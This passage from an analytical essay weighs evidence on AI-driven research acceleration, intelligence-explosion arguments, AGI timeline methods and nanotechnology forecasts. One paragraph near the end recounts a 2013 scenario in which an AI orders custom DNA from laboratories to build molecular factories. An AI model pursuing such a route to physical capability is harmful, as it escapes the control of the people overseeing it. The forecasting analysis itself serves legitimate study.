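| What researchers measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Training image-recognition models, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold |
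| Training language models, 2012–2023 | About 3-fold |
| Reaching the standard of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, in 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| All stages of developing a language model, lower estimate | 3.5-fold |
| All stages of developing a language model, higher estimate | 10-fold |

The figures differ partly because they cover different stages of the work. The lower ones leave out most of what companies do after a model's initial training, which has become an important source of new abilities. Better data may also account for much of the progress. Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most of what is called algorithmic progress actually comes from better data. Some improvements to data, such as filtering out poor text, may be possible only once. Estimates for recent years are especially uncertain because companies have published little about the computing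 power they use.

### What the companies report

Almost all of the following figures come from AI companies, and outsiders have not checked them. The companies are best placed to see how much their own systems contribute to research, but they also have the largest stake in the answer.

Anthropic says that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code in May 2026. Anthropic also compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the same model made them about four times as productive.

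In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. Even at face value, 26% is a modest contribution. If people would otherwise have done all of that work and now spent no time on it, they could do the remaining 74% about 1.35 times as fast. To reach the fourfold gain in the survey, Claude would also have to make the work it doesn't lead about three times as fast.

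OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The increase suggests that the company found these systems useful, but it didn't give the starting share, which could have grown from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.3% to 30%. In September it announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help.

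These measures count how much AI systems do, not how much faster research progresses. Because AI makes code easy to produce, engineers may merge code they wouldn't have bothered to write before. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, the writer Ramez Naam interprets OpenAI's own results on real research tasks as flat, even though other scores rose.

Evidence from outside the companies suggests smaller gains. Technical workers surveyed by METR in early 2026 estimated that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. People may overestimate such gains. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers less productive. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the experiment is better evidence of how reliable people's impressions are than of how AI affects productivity now.

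### Whether AI progress sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues combined the available data to test whether AI progress is now strong enough to accelerate without more staff or chips. Their condition is equivalent to f × r > 1, but they split f into two parts, so that it has three factors:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from better software) > 1

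They estimated the first factor, r, by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in software efficiency by the logarithm of yearly growth in research inputs. Both grew threefold a year, so r is 1. They estimated the third factor by comparing models' ECI scores with the computing power used to train them. A model gains 6.5 points when computing power or efficiency rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For AI progress to sustain its own acceleration, the middle factor must then be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each additional ECI point must make research at least 15% more productive.

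The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 along with its first coding agent. Studies at the time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point has added about 9%, because 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining itself, though the loop seems to be getting stronger.

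They think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. With the twofold gain at the top of METR's survey, each point would have added only 4%. The estimates also cover only the productivity of people, who are one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing power for the rest, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

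However, an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. Suppose the first eight points raised productivity by only 30% in total, because early coding agents weren't much use. For the overall gain to be fourfold, each of the last eight points would have had to add about 15%, which is right at the threshold.

The threshold itself is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast software efficiency has been growing:

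| Assumed yearly growth in software efficiency | r | Gain in research productivity needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

The highest estimate of software progress, a tenfold gain in efficiency each year, doesn't fit the other numbers in the calculation. It would lower the threshold to 7%, so a gain of 9% per point would be enough. But efficiency growth that fast would add 15 points a year to the index, and growth in training compute at its long-run rate of four- to fivefold a year would add about 10 more. The index has risen by only about 14 points a year in total. Threefold growth in efficiency would give a total of about 17, which is much closer.

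The estimate of r is the weakest of the calculation's data-based parts. It uses the same simple division that gave a value almost three times too high for Stockfish. If r for AI were a third of what Cunningham and colleagues assume, each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by 46%. They acknowledge that the method is exact only when growth is steady, and that spending on AI researchers has recently grown much faster than their figure for research inputs implies.

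Even if the product passes 1, it may not stay there. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose that training a model has two stages that each cost $1 million. If AI researchers make the first stage ten times cheaper, the total falls from $2 million to $1.1 million. Making it ten times cheaper again saves only $90,000 more, because the second stage now accounts for most of the cost. McNerney and colleagues found the same pattern in products whose slowest-improving component holds back the rest. In AI research, it would produce a spurt of rapid progress followed by a slowdown, until somebody found a way to improve the second stage.

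AI might also get better at AI research without getting much better at other work. AI agents do best on tasks where they can check their results quickly and cheaply, such as making a program run faster. They may be worse at judging which large, expensive idea is worth trying. If so, progress in software efficiency could accelerate while the abilities that matter to the rest of the economy improved at an ordinary pace.

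Two other feedback loops make acceleration more likely than a calculation for one company on fixed chips suggests. One is that companies learn from one another. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* shows that shared improvements can make an industry's progress amplify itself even when no single company's does. For example, if a company's own advances contribute 0.6 towards the product and its rivals' advances contribute 0.5, the total is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

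Better AI also earns more money, which companies can spend on chips. This loop is already operating. The leading companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, although investors still pay for much of their spending. The loop is slower than the software loop because companies have to build data centres and power supplies, and local opposition, a "wall" in L Rudolf L's terms, can stop them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled because of such opposition in the first three months of 2026.

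## How the three models change forecasts

To turn a belief about difficulty into a date, a forecaster needs a target, a current rate of progress and an assumption about future effort. Suppose a technology must become 100 times better before it is useful, and now improves by 50% a year. With constant effort, the idea production function implies that success is about 11 years away if β is zero, 7 years away if β is −0.2 and 19 years away if β is 0.2. If β is 0.2 but research effort grows by 10% a year, the wait falls to about 11 years. Forecasters can therefore agree on a date while disagreeing about difficulty. Human-level AI is also hard to forecast because nobody knows how much better the technology has to get.

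### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. He bases them on his succession of paradigms, which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes as a cascade of S-curves. He extends this pattern to predict a fusion of human and machine intelligence in the mid-2040s.

*The Singularity Is Near* reaches the two dates in three steps:

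1. A human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and $1,000 of hardware matches it by around 2020.
2. Scientists learn enough about the brain to write equivalent software during the 2020s. By 2029 a machine passes the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a computer from a person by conversation alone.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10²⁶ calculations per second. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, each year's new machines perform 10³⁵. Ten billion human brains perform 10²⁶, so the new machines have a billion times the capacity of humanity.

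The forecast date depends far more on acceleration than on the estimate of the brain's computing power. On the curve Kurzweil fitted in 2001, $1,000 buys 10¹⁶ calculations per second in 2023, and if the brain needs ten times as many, the date moves by only three years. The same curve takes another 26 years to reach 10²⁶, in 2049. At a constant 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips, that improvement would take 58 years, until 2081.

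Hardware has already fallen behind Kurzweil's curve. In 2023, NVIDIA's best consumer graphics card cost about $1,600, close to $1,000 in 2001 money. It performed about 8 × 10¹³ calculations per second with 32-bit numbers and up to four times as many with 16-bit numbers. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, roughly 60 to 250 times as many as the card.

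Kurzweil's broader record depends on who scores it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127 as entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to score a sample of the predictions for 2009, and they found about as many wrong as right. In 2020, 34 volunteers scored 105 predictions for 2019, all from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and judged more than half of them false. He had expected keyboards to be rare by then, for instance. Many of the predictions are vague enough for fair judges to disagree, but the volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous.

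Kurzweil's forecast that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029 may still prove correct. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025 that judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of five-minute tests. Kurzweil's own standard is stricter, because the rules of his 2002 bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor give each judge two hours with each candidate.

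However, a pass in 2029 would be weak evidence for the Kurzweilian model. Hardware became cheaper more slowly than Kurzweil expected, and AI companies made up for it by spending more. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. Kurzweil's forecast could therefore be right because effort grew faster than he assumed, even if progress hadn't become easier.

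### The fruit-tree case against an intelligence explosion

In an *intelligence explosion*, AI systems design better AI systems, which design still better ones, until they far surpass people. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, used a small simulation to argue that this would stall. The simulated field has 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one at a time, each with 100 points of effort, and make the remaining discoveries that give the most impact for those points. Over 100 runs, the first researcher achieved an average impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246.

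Chollet then assumed that a self-improving AI faces an exponential decline of this kind. Suppose each discovery has half the impact of the one before, so that the twentieth has about two millionths the impact of the first. If the first is worth 1, the total can never exceed 2, so the AI's speed levels off. Such an AI would need exponentially growing computing resources to keep progressing, and even then its progress might only be linear.

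The simulation doesn't support such a steep decline. An exponential that fell from 801 to 310 would reach 120 with the third researcher, less than half the actual figure. The stall also depends on a finite pool of discoveries. Chollet acknowledges that new paradigms open new fields, but he models paradigms as another finite pool, so he assumes the point on which the fruit-tree model differs from the other two.

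Chollet's 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, adds arguments that don't depend on the simulation. He argues that intelligence works only together with a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone achieves little. People with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally more power over the world. Civilisation already improves itself through books, computers and science, yet in his view science has advanced only linearly. When one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and the burden of knowledge keeps growing.

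Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He cites AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything people had learned about it, as evidence that the limits of human ability need not limit machines. But Go has exact rules, and a program can quickly play millions of games against itself. A researcher testing a new battery or drug has to wait for the physical result, so the example is much better evidence about software than about technology in general.

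The exchange about linear progress is less conclusive. Yudkowsky replies that world GDP has grown exponentially, which refutes the claim that self-improving systems always progress linearly. Chollet's examples come mostly from physics, mathematics and medicine. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky broadly concedes that recent progress in those fields has been linear, though he blames bureaucracy. To see how difficulty has changed, one has to divide GDP or progress in physics by the effort that produced it.

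The philosopher David Thorstad makes a more careful version of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the fish near the surface are easy to catch and the remaining ones are warier and live deeper. He argues that replacing human researchers with AI doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from the problem and not from whoever works on it. He accepts that AI could advance somewhat beyond present knowledge, but disputes the claim that growth will keep accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, since even a slow rise in difficulty becomes large over many rounds of improvement.

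He is right that difficulty compounds, but in an automated research loop, effort compounds too. In computer chips, one of his main examples, transistor density rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, while research productivity fell 18-fold. If research effort had risen in proportion to density, it would have far more than offset the rise in difficulty. Better AI software can supply that effort itself, and the outcome then depends on r.

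Thorstad's other arguments vary in strength. His point about bottlenecks is a serious problem for any forecast in which experiments or chip factories can't keep pace with AI researchers. He also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration.

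That last finding depends heavily on how progress is measured. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a 400-point advantage means winning odds of ten to one. A program that gains 400 points per decade progresses linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent multiply by ten every decade. Thorstad reasonably asks what it would mean for a machine to be a thousand times more intelligent than a person. But forecasters of accelerating research can avoid that question by measuring how much research the machine does.

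### When effort outruns difficulty

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, puts the disagreement in terms of a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Below 1 the reaction dies out, and above 1 it grows. For AI, k stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky sketches three cases:

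- **Fizzle (k well below 1).** Returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. An AI that invests 1,000 units of work in itself gains 6.91 units, and reinvesting those raises the gain to just 6.915. Low-hanging fruit runs out, and even millions of brilliant AI researchers add little.
- **Combustion (k slightly above 1).** AI speeds up growth gradually, because any single system contributes little compared with the rest of the world economy.
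- **Explosion (k far above 1).** An AI reinvests its gains in better algorithms and more hardware within a short time, without waiting for anyone to build new chip factories.

The fruit-tree model is compatible with all three, since k depends on how fast effort grows as well as on how fast difficulty rises. The uranium example also shows that the speed of growth depends on the delay in the feedback as well as its size. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. A few of the neutrons appeared after a delay. Without that delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Training runs and factory construction similarly delay the feedback in AI.

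Yudkowsky's evidence for a large k is weaker than the framework. He argues, in a summary he calls "incredibly oversimplified", that evolution didn't need exponentially more selection to produce each major gain in intelligence among our ancestors. Even if he is right, natural selection searches very differently from an engineer, so this argument is a poor guide to β for AI software.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a simulation instead of the analogy. The simulation starts when AI can do all AI research. Davidson and Houlden define this as the ability to replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems of equal ability, each thinking 30 times as fast. The number of chips stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software.

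Four inputs drive the result:

| Input | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate speed-up of software progress from automation | 2- to 32-fold | 8-fold |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4–3.6 | 1.2 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6–16 | 11 |
| Gain in speed from extra parallel researchers (the exponent on labour) | 0.15–0.6 | 0.3 |

The immediate speed-up is much smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, because researchers duplicate one another's work and compete for chips. In one calculation, 30 times as many researchers make progress 2.8 times as fast. If each also thinks 30 times as fast, progress speeds up by another factor of 5.5, for a total of about 15. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky guessed that researchers thinking 1,000 times as fast might speed up AI progress 50-fold, which is surprisingly close to the 32-fold speed-up the same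 calculation gives.

Davidson and Houlden draw the inputs at random from their ranges and find about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress happen within a single year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten do. A "year of AI progress" means the progress made in a year at the recent rate, from better software and more computing power together.

The limits enter the model through r, which falls by a fixed amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the ceiling. With the median value of 1.2, progress therefore speeds up at first and slows once r drops below 1. Running the model's equations with the median speed-up and exponent gives these amounts of progress in the first year:

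| Starting value of r | Limits 6 years away | Limits 11 years away | Limits 16 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.4 years | 1.5 years | 1.5 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 years | 4.4 years | 5.2 years |
| 2.4 | 5.8 years | 10 years | 15 years |

When r is 0.6, increasing difficulty is the stronger effect from the start, so progress soon slows and distant limits hardly matter. The initial speed-up still produces more progress in the first year than in an ordinary year. When r is 2.4, the software gets close to its ceiling within the year, so the ceiling largely determines total progress.

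The ceiling is the input with the least evidence behind it. Forethought compares the computing needed to train such an AI with the computing a human brain does in 30 years, then guesses how much better than the brain an ideal learner could be. Better data alone might be worth a factor of anywhere from 3 to 300. The estimates of r share the weaknesses of the historical data they are based on. Davidson and Houlden also point out that weaker AI systems may make many of the easiest improvements before full automation arrives, although a version of the model that allows for this gives similar results.

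The simulation is evidence against the strongest form of Thorstad's claim, that rising difficulty makes a large acceleration implausible. It gives some support to his doubts that an acceleration would last long, because in all nine cases the limits end the acceleration before the model stops running.

### Forecasting from a record of failure

Someone who accepts the random model can't forecast a date by extending a curve, because the missing key technology might arrive next year or in a century. They can still estimate a probability from how long people have tried without success, using a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century.

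Suppose that every year has the same chance of success, p, and that before anyone tries, all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After n failures in a row, the chance that the next year also fails is (n + 1)/(n + 2). AI researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. After 70 years without success, the chance of ten more failures is:

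71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 = 71/81 ≈ 0.88

The chance of success in the next ten years is therefore about 12%.

Davidson (2021) explains in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* why this is too high. Before any research, Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which was too optimistic for such an ambitious project in 1956. Correcting this early optimism also lowers the later probabilities, because the record of failure is no longer the only reason for doubt.

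Davidson's correction is to choose the chance of success in the first year from comparable cases. He lists 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields eventually reached, with a median time of 75 years. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of a solution in any given year. From these and two other comparisons, all of which he calls fairly weak, he settles on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. If the first-year chance is 1/N, the chance of failing for another m years after n failures becomes:

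(N + n − 1) / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 300, n = 70 and m = 10, the chance of success falls from 12% to 2.6%. With N = 100, it is 5.6%.

This still counts 1956, when a handful of people worked on AI, the same as 2026. A year is a poor unit if research effort has grown. Davidson gives an extreme example in which someone argues that people have wanted to automate work since 5000 BC. Counting all those years equally cuts his central estimate for AGI (artificial general intelligence) by 2036 from 4% to 0.2%. Weighting each year by economic growth instead makes all the years before 1956 count as only about 220 modern ones, and the estimate is 2.7%.

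Davidson therefore also defines trials by research effort. In one version, every 1% increase in the total researcher-years so far has the same chance of producing AGI. In another, each trial is a 1% increase in the computing power of the largest training run. He sets the chance per trial so that a field growing at the typical 4.3% a year gives the same answer as counting calendar years. AI research has grown faster, at perhaps 11% a year, so each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials.

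More trials per year means more past failures as well as more future chances. With a low first-trial probability, though, the failures matter less than the extra chances. The same method, brought forward to 2026, gives:

| What counts as a trial | Past failures, in ordinary research years | Trials in the next ten years, in the same unit | Chance of AGI in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 70 | 10 | 2.6% |
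| 1% more researcher-years, growing 11% a year | 174 | 25 | 5% |
| 1% more computing power, growing 4.5-fold a year since 2020 | 236 | 71 | 12% |

The last row also assumes, as Davidson does, that doubling all past research is worth about as much as five doublings of computing power. If training runs grew only about twofold a year from now on, the chance would be 6%. So the forecast depends more on how fast effort will grow than on the 70 years of failure.

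In 2021, Davidson estimated the probability of AGI by 2036 at 4% when counting years, 8% when counting researcher-years and 15% when counting computing power. Combining these estimates, and allowing that AGI may be impossible, he arrived at 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. Spending has since grown much faster than in his cautious scenario, in which the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036. According to Altman, OpenAI spent more than that to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

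These forecasts implicitly assume that progress gets harder. If the number of researchers stays constant, each year adds a smaller percentage to the total research already done, so the yearly chance of success keeps falling. Davidson justifies measuring research in percentage increases by using the idea production function with a positive β. The forecasts therefore follow the random model in treating the breakthrough's location as unknown, and the fruit-tree model in assuming that each additional unit of effort achieves less.

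The method's main drawback is that it ignores how capable AI systems already are. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term probabilities too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. Now it makes them too low, because AI systems can complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. A forecaster would start with the method's probabilities and adjust them for that evidence, and by 2026 the adjustment should be large.

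### Current AI forecasts

The most aggressive of the well-known forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of AI Futures estimated that METR's time horizon doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a working year of about 2,000 hours is seven doublings away. What happens to difficulty along the way changes the date considerably:

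| Time needed for each doubling | AI completes year-long tasks |
|---|---|
| Each takes 10% less than the one before | January 2028 |
| Constant at 4.25 months | September 2028 |
| Each takes 10% more than the one before | July 2029 |

*AI 2027* gave substantial weight to the Kurzweilian model. One argument for it is that a system able to plan and correct itself over a month may need few new skills to work for a year. Another is that AI increasingly does the research, though this adds effort without making each doubling easier. Forethought gives roughly a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would be faster than the median scenario in *AI 2027*.

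The dates in the table are for AI reaching a 50% success rate on tasks that resemble METR's, not for AGI. Most of these tasks involve software and have results that a computer can check.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports a much later date. It regularly surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. In its June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Together, the experts' figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050.

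Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. AI could automate most AI research long before it met that standard. The panelists also don't share a view about difficulty, so a median of 2050 could come from people who expect research to get harder or from people who expect AI to master law or management slowly. The institute itself says recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

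Still, the panel is far more confident than a forecaster who relies on the record of failure to build AGI. Davidson, who took that approach in 2021, gave a central estimate of a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Most of the difference must come from evidence about what AI systems can do, which his method leaves out.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". His reasoning is close to the fruit-tree model with limited effort. By one standard estimate, halving a language model's error takes about a million times as much computing power. Companies have managed such increases so far, partly by moving into cheap new areas such as reinforcement learning.

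A cheap area becomes expensive to scale up as its share of the total cost grows. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of the cost of training a model, a tenfold increase in spending on it raises the total by 9%. Once it takes up half, a tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Progress can slow at that point even if difficulty stays the same, because the company can no longer afford to raise its effort at the old rate.

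Ord's forecast concerns 2027 onwards, so steady progress up to September 2026 doesn't refute it. The forecast would be wrong if software improvements could replace the extra computing power, as they do in Davidson and Houlden's simulations when r is high, or if revenue from AI kept growing fast enough to pay for ever larger training runs. AI Futures and Ord could agree about β and still reach opposite conclusions, because AI Futures expects AI to supply the additional effort and Ord expects companies to run short of it.

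### Nanotechnology

The same methods give much less certain forecasts for *molecular nanotechnology*, in which tiny machines would build products atom by atom. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). L Rudolf L, on Strata of the World, suggests it could bring growth rates like those of Moore's law to physical technology. Hall expects it to combine with nuclear power and AI in a "Second Atomic Age". He calls biotechnology the "low-pressure steam" of nanotechnology, meaning its crude early form.

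Under the Kurzweilian model, molecular manufacturing should be close by now. *The Singularity Is Near* forecast that devices in the 2020s would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. No such device is close to being built, and this forecast has failed more clearly than any of Kurzweil's dates for AI.

A believer in the fruit-tree model would see the early successes as the easy part. In 1989, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms, but placing a few atoms on a cold surface is very different from building a working machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that the "fingers" of a molecular assembler would be too fat and too sticky to put atoms where they were needed. Drexler replied that his designs didn't need such fingers. If Smalley was right, the difficulty rises abruptly, and extra effort may not overcome it.

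After 40 years without success since Drexler's book, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of success in the next ten years. Davidson's central first-year chance of 1 in 300 lowers this to 3%. But both figures assume that people have been seriously trying. If few people worked on the original goal, as Hall's account of relabelled research suggests, 40 years without success are weak evidence of its difficulty, and a serious programme could run more trials in ten years than have been run so far.

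On the random model, a forecast depends mainly on which prerequisites are missing. In Yudkowsky's 2013 scenario, an AI learns to predict the structure of proteins, orders custom DNA from laboratories and soon has molecular factories. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction, at least for single proteins, but no molecular factories have followed. Evidently other steps were still missing, such as designing new proteins that fit together into a machine, and testing them. If four such steps remained and each independently had a 50% chance of being achieved within ten years, the chance of achieving all four in that time would be about 6%.

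Even a factory that could copy itself wouldn't, on its own, make invention easier. If each factory made one copy a month, there would be about 4,000 after a year, but they would all make products that somebody already knew how to design. Research could speed up because cheap laboratory equipment would increase research effort, but β would stay the same.

### A century of similar forecasts?

L Rudolf L remarks that the choice between the Kurzweilian and random models may not matter in practice for a century. This assumes that AI and nanotechnology are nearby valleys, where progress is easy. The claim is plausible for the next decade or so, because rapid progress inside a valley would look the same whether difficulty was falling everywhere or only the local terrain was favourable. Progress could also look much the same under the fruit-tree model if AI supplied enough additional research.

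However, the forecast depends mostly on whether a valley is close, and the random model gives no reason to believe that one is until there is direct evidence. That evidence is now strong for AI and weak for nanotechnology. Someone who holds the Kurzweilian model would be confident about both, and so would give a much higher probability to molecular factories by 2040 than someone who relied only on the record so far.

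A century is also too long, because fast progress uses up a valley sooner. In Forethought's median case, once AI can do all the research, AI software can improve by the equivalent of 11 years of progress at the recent rate before it reaches its limits. When r is 2.4, about 10 of those 11 years' worth of progress happens in the first year. More chips, robots and new scientific instruments could extend this fast progress, but each has its own limits. On the Kurzweilian model, another, easier field would open at about the time AI software reached its limits. On the random model, the next valley could take a year or fifty years to find, even with millions of AI researchers looking for it.
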